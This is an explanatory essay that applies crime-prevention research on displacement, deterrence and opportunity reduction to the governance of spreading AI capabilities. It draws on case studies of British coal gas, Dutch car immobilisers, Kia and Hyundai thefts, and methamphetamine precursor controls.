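# Preventing dangerous AI development when many actors have the means: lessons from crime prevention

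## How capabilities spread and how crime is prevented

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and technical controls meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. An AI system that can break into computer networks, or help someone design a biological weapon, is very expensive to build at first, and governments can monitor the few companies that can afford it. As the cost falls and copies of finished systems circulate, many more people, firms and states can build or run a system of the same ability, which is called the *spread of capabilities*. This raises the questions of which controls still work once many actors have the means, and where dangerous activity moves when one route is closed.

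Criminologists have studied a similar problem for some fifty years. Almost anyone can get a car or a screwdriver, nobody knows in advance who will misuse one, and the police cannot watch everybody. So a branch of criminology studied the situations in which crimes happen and how offenders respond when a crime becomes harder to commit, rather than why some people become criminals.

### How people build, change and copy a model

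Modern AI models run on specialised chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a common one, Nvidia's H100, sold for about $26,000 in 2025, and leading developers use many thousands of them. Training a language model means feeding it text and gradually adjusting billions of internal numbers, called *model weights*, until it predicts the text well. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the *training compute*. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10^25 operations.

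In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as harmless assistants. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests at this stage. This training is one of several *safeguards*, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Others include filters, monitoring and account bans.

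The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own or rented chips without the developer knowing. They can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further, to add a skill or make it refuse less often, at a small fraction of the original cost. Someone without the weights can instead use *distillation*, which means asking someone else's model many questions and training a smaller model on the answers so that it gains some of the larger one's abilities.

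A capability can spread to new actors in several ways. As training gets cheaper, a newcomer can eventually afford to build it from scratch. A developer can also publish a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, which makes it an *open-weight model* that anyone may download, run and change. Pilz and colleagues stress that nobody can reverse such a release. Others can copy a capability by distillation, which needs only ordinary access to a model over the internet. A competitor, a state or a well-organised terrorist group can also steal a model.

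These routes require different resources, which affects how they can be blocked. A newcomer who trains a model from scratch needs many chips and skilled people. Someone who downloads a model needs few of either, only enough hardware to run it, and that cost is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. A developer that sells access over the internet without releasing the weights keeps some control, because it can monitor what customers do and cut them off.

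### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown built a small formal model of the first route, cheaper training. It begins with an investment *i*, in dollars. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, and the function f_h describes how many operations the money buys. Algorithms turn the operations into performance, and the function f_a describes how well they do it. Put together:

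p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips and training methods improve, so both functions rise over time. As a result, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*, and the performance that a given investment buys rises, which they call the *performance effect*. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect is the curve's shift to the left, and the performance effect is the same shift measured upward.

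The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

In the formula, *performance* means only something a developer can measure directly, such as the error a model makes in predicting text. A *capability* is what the model can do in the world, and it may appear suddenly while performance improves slowly. Performance can also fail to reflect capabilities because, as Kaplan explains, a prediction score taken after the first stage of training leaves out everything the model learns in the second.

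Pilz and colleagues imagine a dangerous capability X and three investors with different budgets. The largest investor reaches X first, a smaller company can afford it some time later, and an individual can afford it later still. Meanwhile, the performance effect increases what the largest investor can achieve with its budget, so by the time the smaller company has X, the leader may have reached a more dangerous capability Y. The leader can stay ahead even as X spreads. A government that oversees only the largest investors will therefore see each new danger early but will not see it spread to others.

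Pilz and colleagues call the time between a capability's first appearance under restricted access and its wide availability the *critical period*, or more plainly, a *head start*. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a plain-language summary by Heim and Pilz, argues that governments should use this time to learn from the leading companies what is coming and to put defences in place. The leader's better model can help, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

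That works only where defence is feasible. A very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer brings a meaningful improvement, and developers who were behind catch up.

Some dangerous models take little computation to train, so the leading developers may have almost no head start in building them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues describe specialised biological tools like this as an exception to their rule that dangerous capabilities appear first at the leading developers.

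The basic model makes three simplifying assumptions, which are then dropped one at a time. The first is that every actor's spending stays constant. In fact, the leaders have raised theirs steeply, which widens their advantage. (GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020; GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.) The second is that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time. The third is that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. That stops being true when developers release models openly, and the leaders' head start then shrinks to the lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones.

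### From a billion dollars to a million

How long is the head start when training is the only route? A calculation needs a yearly rate for algorithms and another for chips.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of about six each year. It fits the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale of capability, C, and relates C to training compute F by the equation C = k log F + b, where *k* is how much a model gains from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stayed the same and only the size varied, *k* averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

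Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubled every 2.07 years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. The group's newer estimate, for chips sold since 2023, is 1.49-fold a year, which changes the result very little.

Multiplied together, the two factors reduce the cost of a given capability by a factor of 8.4 each year. A training run that costs $1 billion today costs about $119 million after one year, $14 million after two and $1.7 million after three. It reaches $1 million after ln(1000) / ln(8.4) years, or about 3.2. By the same formula, an actor with $100 million to spend would wait 1.1 years, and one with $10,000 would wait 5.4 years.

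Ho and colleagues call their estimate of 3.2 highly uncertain, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because *k* differs widely between model families. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, looked specifically at followers. It traced the model that needed the least compute to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. The compute required fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages. The table keeps hardware at 1.4 times a year and changes only the rate for algorithms.

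| Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Where the rate comes from | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ho and colleagues, low end | 20.5 |
| 3-fold | Earlier estimate for 2012–2023, quoted by MIRI | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.2 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.6 |

The fastest rates deserve some suspicion. A LessWrong commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result relies on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a capability level wasted compute, the next one to reach it will look like a breakthrough. The commenter conceded that this does happen and that followers benefit from it, but it is weak evidence of how fast methods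 improve in general.

All these figures rest on the assumption that everyone gets the improvements, which is probably false. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observe that new methods now spread mostly through leaks, people changing jobs, or others having the same idea. Access to cost-effective chips is also unequal. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers roughly two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold in late 2025, at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would likely pay more.

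Algorithmic progress may also benefit large training runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier finding that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from a small model one by one, added published estimates for the others, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They argue that most of the remaining gain appears only in large training runs. Switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one. If this pattern holds, the rate of progress measured on the largest models overstates the gains for a million-dollar run, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls more slowly as it gets lower.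 Their experiments used very small models, so the figures for large scale are extrapolations.

However, distillation may make a follower's costs fall faster than the leader's methods improve. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because they wanted to measure algorithms alone, but followers are free to use distillation. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, gives distillation as a reason why matching an existing capability could get cheaper faster than the frontier advances.

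The example also counts only the cost of computing for one successful run. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data collection, which may not get cheaper at the same rate. It also treats capability as one number, averaged over tests weighted toward mathematics and reasoning. The skill a government worries about could spread sooner or later than that average. Three years is a reasonable figure for planning, as long as it isn't treated as a forecast.

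### Why opportunity matters in crime

Two accounts of offending underlie the prevention work. The *rational choice* account holds that offenders make a rough and often hurried judgement about whether an act is worth it. *Focusing on specific settings to prevent crime*, guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes offenders as maximising reward while minimising risk, both in deciding whether to offend and in choosing a method. On this view, a fraudster who wants an AI model to write convincing emails will pick the one that gives the least trouble for the money.

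The *routine activity* account explains crime through the patterns of everyday life. For a theft or an assault to happen, a likely offender has to meet a suitable target when no capable guardian is around. The guardian is seldom a police officer. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) give the examples of a neighbour, a doorman or a co-worker, who can prevent crime just by being there. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of criminals does not. Felson and Clarke attribute the burglary wave of the 1960s and 1970s in America and western Europe partly to more homes standing empty in the daytime as women took full-time jobs. Household goods also got lighter, and the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

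A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is a guardian of this sort, because it can see what its customers ask for. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own hardware has the same tool without that guardian.

*Opportunity reduction*, which criminologists call situational crime prevention, means preventing an act by making it harder, riskier or less rewarding, without changing anyone's motives. Felson and Clarke listed four families of methods in 1998. The current version has five families and 25 techniques, and the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* credits it to Cornish and Clarke in 2003. The everyday examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*; the AI examples are illustrations.

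| Family | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks | A developer stores weights so that no single employee can copy them |
| Increase the risks | Burglar alarms | A cloud company checks who is renting thousands of chips |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags that spoil stolen clothes | Software makers fix flaws before an attacker's model can use them |
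| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | Competing developers agree on a testing period, so neither rushes for fear of the other |
| Remove excuses | Signatures on customs declarations | A download page makes users sign a list of forbidden uses |

Crime prevention methods have to fit the crime closely. People steal cars to joyride, to strip them for parts or to sell them abroad, and a lock that stops a teenage joyrider may not stop an export gang. A control on AI will likewise work better if it is designed to prevent a particular misuse.

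Felson and Clarke argue that new products are stolen most while they are growing popular and selling in bulk, and less once nearly everyone owns one, because something everybody has is hardly worth stealing. When they wrote, laptops were at the high-theft stage and calculators had passed it. This pattern applies less well to AI. A model that helps with cyberattacks stays useful to an attacker however many other people have it, so widespread access would not reduce misuse in the same way.

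### Displacement and spillover benefits

The obvious objection to all this is that a determined person will just do something else. *Displacement* is the move of prevented activity elsewhere, and criminologists distinguish six kinds: by place, time, target, method, offence and offender. Suppose cloud companies in one country begin to check everyone who rents a large number of chips, and a group there wants to train a model for attacking computer networks. It may

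- rent its chips in another country (place);
- hurry to finish the training before the checks begin (time);
- fine-tune an open-weight model and skip the large training run (method).

The group may also switch from attacking well-defended banks to attacking hospitals (target), or from hacking to fraud (offence). If it gives up altogether, another group may take its place (offender).

How much of this happens depends on whether opportunity causes crime, which is disputed. Clarke later wrote that if opportunity is a true cause, reducing it should reduce crime, but if it only determines when and where crimes occur, reducing it should merely move them. Felson and Clarke argue that opportunity is a cause because no crime can happen without the physical opportunity. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since a motivated person may easily find an opportunity somewhere else.

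Experiments give Felson and Clarke's argument better support. In one they cite, researchers dropped stamped, addressed letters in the street, and passers-by were less likely to post the ones with money in them. Many of the people who kept those letters had presumably not gone out looking for something to steal. Evaluations of real prevention measures also support the argument. Felson and Clarke report that most found little displacement and none found complete displacement, although the rates vary a good deal from case to case.

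Partial displacement can still leave people better off, even if the number of attempts stays the same, because offenders may move to a method that is slower or does less damage. It can also make things worse. A rule that pushes people from a monitored service to an open-weight model on their own machines would leave them unmonitored, and the drop in misuse on the monitored service would be mistaken for success.

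A crime prevention measure sometimes reduces harm beyond what it was designed to cover. Criminologists call this "diffusion of benefits", though *spillover benefit* is a clearer term. Felson and Clarke attribute it to offenders overestimating a measure's reach, because they know that something has changed but not exactly what the measure covers. An AI company that bans accounts for requesting one kind of attack code might find that requests for other kinds fall as well, because users cannot tell what triggers a ban. The effect depends on that uncertainty, which soon disappears for someone who can test a safeguard in private as often as they like.

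### Deterrence as a sum

*Deterrence* is prevention through fear of a penalty. In its simplest form an offender compares the gain G from an act with the probability q of a penalty multiplied by its size L, and goes ahead if

G > q × L

Suppose a company could save $20 million by skipping a legally required safety test. The fine is $200 million, but regulators catch only one offender in twenty, so the expected penalty is $10 million and skipping the test pays. If regulators caught three in twenty, the expected penalty would be $30 million and skipping the test would no longer pay. Tripling the fine to $600 million at the original detection rate would also raise the expected penalty to $30 million.

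Criminologists generally put more weight on the certainty of punishment than on its severity. The two are interchangeable in theory, but people do not behave quite like that. Speed also matters. A fine that arrives after years of litigation has less effect on what a firm decides this year, and a firm that expects to be bankrupt or bought by then may ignore it.

Deterrence overlaps with the "increase the risks" family, but it requires more of the authorities. A lock works even if nobody ever identifies the burglar, whereas a penalty works only if someone can detect the act, find out who did it and punish them. In AI, any of these conditions may not be met. Deterrence is also of little use when the harm is so large that no later punishment could make up for it.

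### Careless developers, malicious users and rival states

The offenders in this comparison with crime prevention are people and organisations, although a growing literature, including *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025), treats AI agents themselves as possible offenders. These people and organisations fall into three groups, which react differently to the same control.

*Careless developers* build or release something dangerous without wanting the harm. They may be in a hurry, short of money or convinced that somebody else has checked. Clear rules, required tests and safe default settings work well for this group because most of them have no strong reason to evade such measures. Fines can work too, since a company can be found and has assets to pay with. The main worry is that if testing is expensive and competitors skip it, developers may deliberately skip it too to save money.

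*Malicious users* want to cause harm, or want money and accept the harm. Rules do little to deter them, while effort and the risk of detection do more. Displacement by method should be expected, because someone set on fraud doesn't care which model they use. Most malicious users have small budgets. In the billion-dollar example, this puts them years behind the leaders if they have to train a model themselves, but hardly behind at all if they can download one.

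*Rival states* have money, engineers and time, and no foreign court can readily fine them. They may see a control as a threat and build their own supply of whatever it denies them. In the example, a state with $100 million to spend on a training run would be about a year behind. Pilz and colleagues note that the performance gap is widest for individuals, while authoritarian states and irresponsible companies could train models much closer to the frontier. That makes it harder to defend against them with a better model. Delaying a state can still be worthwhile, particularly if the defender uses the time.

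A government might require anyone training a model above a certain amount of compute to report it first. A careless developer would file the report and might run a test it would otherwise have skipped. A malicious user would stay below the limit, most likely by fine-tuning an existing model, and a rival state would train at home and report nothing. Compliance would look excellent to anyone who checked only the filed reports, because those reports would leave out both the
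malicious user and the rival state.

The groups also supply one another. When a careless developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, malicious users and rival states receive them the same day, without having to wait for training to get cheaper.

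## Domestic gas and car immobilisers

The easiest time to study whether people switch to another method is when one disappears for nearly everyone. That happened with the poisonous gas once piped into British homes, and with cars that thieves could start without a key. In the United States, the reverse happened when a way to steal two makes of car suddenly became public knowledge, and the manufacturers had to repair cars already on the road.

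### Suicide and domestic gas

In the early 1960s, the gas supplied to British homes contained carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that between 1960 and 1971 suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group, in step with the fall in carbon monoxide. Kreitman considered other explanations, including a change in how officials classified deaths, and concluded that the removal of carbon monoxide probably caused the decline.

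The total number of suicides in England and Wales fell too, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, a drop of 35%, while suicides were rising in most other European countries (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988, *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*). Domestic gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

These figures allow a rough estimate of substitution. Forty per cent of 5,714 is about 2,290 gas deaths. Total deaths fell by 2,021, so deaths by other means rose by roughly 270. If all of those people would otherwise have used gas, substitution offset about 12% of the fall in gas deaths. The estimate assumes that the number of suicides would have stayed level without the change, which nobody can know.

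Kreitman did find that suicide by other means had generally increased, markedly in some groups. In certain age and sex groups, this increase seemed to offset the fall in suicides by gas. A worsening economy may explain part of the increase. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by means other than gas from 1955 to 1980. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two series that rise over the same decades will correlate. For 1964 to 1974 alone, the correlation was 0.70.

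Results are less clear from Scotland and the Netherlands, where the change of gas had a smaller effect on total suicides. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, thought a general rise in suicide in both countries had masked the benefit, but they could not rule out that people had turned to other methods.

Even so, the result for England and Wales is hard to reconcile with the idea that determined people always find another way. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that suicide depends partly on access to a method that the person finds neither too difficult nor repugnant, and that this strengthens the general case for reducing opportunities. Applying this to organised crime is a large step, though, because nobody stood to make money by finding a replacement for the old gas, whereas a fraud gang or a hostile state can keep looking for alternatives for years.

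### Engine immobilisers in the Netherlands

Car thieves do have a financial motive. An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that prevents hot-wiring by blocking a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition. In 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring one in every new passenger car from October 1998. Manufacturers began to comply early, and the share of new Dutch cars with the device rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998 (van Ours and Vollaard, *The Engine Immobilizer*, 2013).

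Simply comparing cars with and without the device would be misleading, because the protected cars are newer and a car's age affects its risk of theft. Van Ours and Vollaard therefore used the fact that different models got the device in different years. The Volkswagen Golf had it as standard from 1995, for example, and the Ford Escort only from 1998. They took 24 models and calculated a theft rate for each model, year of manufacture and calendar year from 1995 to 2008, which gave 3,597 observations. Their basic equation was

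ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with the device as standard) + fixed effects

The fixed effects control for calendar year and for a car's age, model and year of manufacture. The coefficient β is the effect of the device after these controls.

The estimate of β was −0.72, but some of that gap arose because thieves turned to unprotected cars. Van Ours and Vollaard measured this shift by comparing theft rates for older cars before and after protected versions of the same model went on sale, and found an increase of 0.26. Subtracting that leaves a net fall of 0.46. The standard error of the 0.26 estimate is half its size, so the true increase could be close to zero or about twice as large.

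The working paper reports these numbers as falls of 72% and 46% and a rise of 26%, which is inaccurate for changes this large. The numbers are changes in a natural logarithm, so falls of 0.72 and 0.46 mean reductions of 51% and 37%, and a rise of 0.26 means an increase of 30%. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the version published in the *Economic Journal*, puts the net reduction at 40%, which is the better figure to use. It calculates that preventing one theft requires fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, a total of €1,700. Estimates of what a vehicle theft costs society start at about €5,000.

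Immobilisers protected cheap cars much more than expensive ones. Converted to percentages, the estimated fall in thefts was about half for the two cheapest classes of car, just under 30% for compact and mid-size cars, and 15% for executive cars, though the last figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Yet thieves had been stealing new executive cars at about four times the rate of new city cars. Van Ours and Vollaard connect the uneven protection with police accounts of two kinds of thief. Joyriders and people who wanted a lift home after a night out took cheap cars parked in the street, and the device stopped them. Professionals who stole cars to sell had reason to put in more work.

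Some thieves switched to stealing keys from showrooms, restaurants and homes, or hauling cars away on a truck. These methods take more time and carry more risk than hot-wiring, and apparently only a minority of thieves used them. Thieves took about ten years to learn to defeat immobilisers electronically, which required technical knowledge that a casual thief lacked. Motorcycle theft was falling throughout the period, so there is no sign that car thieves moved to motorcycles, although van Ours and Vollaard didn't look into other crimes.

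Carmakers later created a new weakness with keyless entry. In 2018, Dutch police asked drivers to switch it off after thieves around The Hague emptied cars without forcing a door or window, according to NL Times' *“Keyless entry” systems at fault in Hague-area auto theft surge* (2018).

Dutch national figures are consistent with a lasting reduction in car theft. DutchNews.nl's *Car thefts fall to record low* (2015) reports 25,000 stolen vehicles in 2000 and 10,712 in 2014. Owners recovered only 25% to 30% of stolen cars that were two to five years old, as we would expect if professionals committed much of the remaining theft. Farrell and Brown (2016) cite studies from Australia, England and Wales, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States that link better vehicle security to falling theft.

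The Dutch immobiliser rule became more effective over time because almost every car on the road is replaced within about 25 years. Each year thieves had fewer easy targets, and less theft shifted to older cars. Open-weight AI models do not wear out, so even if developers put better safeguards on every new model from tomorrow, a malicious user could keep running today's models indefinitely. The older models would lose their appeal only once they became much less useful than the protected ones.

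### Kia and Hyundai thefts in the United States

The United States had no such rule. Most manufacturers fitted immobilisers anyway, but Hyundai and Kia did so less often. For the 2015 model year, immobilisers were standard on 26% of their vehicle series, compared with 96% for all other manufacturers, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), an analysis of insurance claims by the Highway Loss Data Institute.

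For years few people took advantage of this. Then teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves using a simple method to steal these cars, and in June 2022 the videos spread across social media. Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, compared thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other cars in 60 large cities, before and after that month. Kia and Hyundai thefts rose by 656% relative to the others, from about 10 a month in an average city to 75, or some 64,000 extra thefts in 15 months.

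The cars had not changed, but people knew more about them. Rollins supports this explanation by dividing cities by how many Facebook friendships linked them to Milwaukee. The increase was about 55% larger in the more closely connected cities.

The videos seem to have drawn in people who would not otherwise have stolen a car. If the same criminals had just switched to an easier target, thefts of other cars or other crimes should have fallen, but neither did. In the well-connected cities, thefts of other makes rose a little, perhaps because the police were overstretched. The new thieves seem to have been mostly in their late teens and early twenties. That age pattern comes from arrests, which may overstate the share of teenagers, since criminologists quoted by Fortune (2023) warned that inexperienced teenagers are more likely to get caught. This would not affect the evidence that thefts increased.

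Hyundai tried to suppress the information by asking TikTok and other platforms to remove the videos, but Fortune reported that new ones kept appearing and more waves of theft followed. In February 2023 the two companies began to offer a free software update for the cars. It stops the engine from starting without a key, but only if the driver has locked the doors with the key fob.

The Highway Loss Data Institute found 46% fewer theft claims for updated cars than for eligible cars without the update, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. Vandalism claims were 50% higher, probably because thieves broke into updated cars and then couldn't start them. The comparison adjusts for location, driver's age and other factors, but owners chose whether to get the update. Careful owners may also park more safely, which could explain part of the drop in thefts.

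By December 2024 only about 40% of eligible cars had the update. Theft claims also fell for the rest. This could be a spillover benefit of the update, but the videos may also have gone out of fashion.

Thieves could often bypass the update, according to the states that investigated the companies. In Minneapolis and Saint Paul, thefts of the two makes had risen from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) describes the companies' agreement with 35 attorneys general. The companies will offer a metal ignition protector for every affected car and fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the United States. They estimate that the protectors could cost over $500 million. In Saint Paul, the two makes still accounted for 22% of stolen vehicles in 2025, compared with a third in 2023 and 3.8%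 in 2020.

A published technique for getting past an AI model's safeguards also cannot be made secret again. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least update every customer's version at once, which Hyundai and Kia could not do. The developer of an open-weight model is in a worse position than the carmakers, because a malicious user will decline the update. The remaining defence is to protect whatever the model might be used to attack, which depends on many separate owners acting in time.

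### How often crime moves

Individual cases can be unusual, so criminologists have also compared results across many evaluations. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention that looked for displacement or spillover benefit. These contained 574 checks, because one evaluation might look at several places or several kinds of displacement. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and spillover benefit in 27%. The breakdown below, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, covers 572 of the checks.

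| Kind of movement | Checks | Displacement found | Spillover benefit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. The standard of proof was low. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or spillover, and that many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer.

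To find out how much crime moved, researchers use the *weighted displacement quotient*. It compares the change in a neighbouring area with the change in the target area, after dividing both by crime in a control area to remove the general trend. With A for the target area, B for the neighbouring area and C for the control area, and 0 and 1 for before and after:

quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

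Suppose a town puts better locks on the houses in one district. Burglaries there fall from 100 to 60, burglaries next door rise from 50 to 60, and burglaries in a control district stay at 200. The numerator is 10/200 = 0.05 and the denominator is −40/200 = −0.2, so the quotient is −0.25. This means that a quarter of the prevented burglaries moved next door, and the town still has 30 fewer burglaries overall. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement cancelled the whole gain, and a positive quotient would mean that crime fell next door as well.

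The quotient depends heavily on the choice of control area. If burglaries in the control district had fallen from 200 to 180, the same counts in the other two districts would give a quotient of −0.5, because some of the fall in the target district would have happened anyway and the neighbouring district should have improved too.

Only 13 of the studies in Guerette and Bowers's review had the data for this kind of analysis. Where crime moved to nearby places, the increase there was on average smaller than the gain from the intervention. Later meta-analyses, which pool the measured effects of several studies, reached similar conclusions. Bowers and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of policing aimed at particular places in 2011, and Johnson and colleagues updated the work on situational prevention in 2012. Both found that spillover benefit was at least as likely as displacement. The two reviews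 share some underlying studies, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

Little crime moves, partly because moving takes effort. Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know, and someone who occasionally shoplifts from the local supermarket is unlikely to travel across town to do it. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43% said they would look for another opportunity after being thwarted. Career criminals and people who offend for money or to pay for drugs are more likely to persist, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Even then, displacement isn't certain. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes.

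### Does the finding carry over to AI?

The reviews show that crime does not always move elsewhere when one opportunity is blocked, so displacement does not make prevention pointless. But their reassuring averages are much less useful for predicting what happens when a government or company restricts access to a dangerous AI capability.

Most of the evidence is about common, local and often impulsive crime, and almost half of the checks looked only at movement between places. The effort of travelling to an unfamiliar neighbourhood discourages burglars from moving. Someone who loses access to one AI model faces much less effort, because they can download another in an afternoon and ask it questions in the same plain language.

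The most worrying kind of displacement with AI is a change of method, and only 49 of the 572 checks looked for it. Follow-up periods were also usually short. A two-year evaluation of the Dutch immobilisers would have ended long before thieves learned to defeat them electronically. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that some displacement is undetectable, because offenders may move to another jurisdiction or to offences that few victims report. It gives internet fraud as an example of an offence that is hard to detect. The table has no row for new offenders who replace those who give up.

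A further difficulty arises with rare catastrophes. A town that prevents three quarters of its burglaries has done very well, and the remaining quarter is a tolerable loss. If a single success could kill thousands of people, the number to watch is the chance of at least one. For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that 1,000 groups each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster.

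| Situation | Attempts that remain | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 1,000 | 63% |
| A control stops three quarters | 250 | 22% |
| The same, but a quarter of those stopped find an equally good route | about 438 | 35% |
| The same control with no displacement, but ten times as many groups try | 2,500 | 92% |

The control is well worth having, since it cuts the risk by about two thirds, or by almost half with some displacement. But as capabilities spread, more groups can try. With ten times as many groups, the risk with the same control is higher than the original risk without it. The control would have to stop 97.5% of attempts to bring the risk back to 22%.

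These calculations assume that all attempts are equally dangerous and independent of one another, and both assumptions are probably wrong. As with the Kia videos, one published method can raise everybody's chances at once. Ability also varies, and the Dutch results suggest that a control works best on the least capable. If ten of the 1,000 groups are skilled, with a 5% chance each, and the other 990 have a 0.05% chance each, the overall risk is 64%. A control that stopped every unskilled group but none of the skilled ones would prevent 99% of attempts, but would only reduce the risk to 40%.

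## Methamphetamine ingredients

The Dutch immobilisers seem to have done least to stop professionals who stole cars to sell. Drug producers resemble those professionals. They have paying customers, lose money whenever production stops, and can change suppliers, ingredients or country. Researchers have studied producers' responses to ingredient shortages most closely for methamphetamine, a powerful synthetic stimulant.

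Illegal methamphetamine producers in the United States long relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which drug companies also use in cold and allergy medicines. Both are *precursors*, ingredients that become part of the finished drug. Making methamphetamine is fairly simple, but *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that making these precursors takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, a Correctional News summary of a newspaper investigation, reports that only nine factories worldwide make them. The precursors were therefore a *chokepoint*, a step that most routes to a harm must pass through and that few parties control.

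### The 1995 shortage

In mid-1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers whose chemicals were reaching illegal producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in *The War on Drugs*.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
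| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

After four months, the drug on sale was still weaker than before and fewer people were ending up in hospital, but an official who watched only the price would have concluded that the effect was over.

The newspaper investigation reported that crime fell along with addiction. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial reduction in property or violent crime. Their result is easier to believe, because crime was falling across the country in those years anyway.

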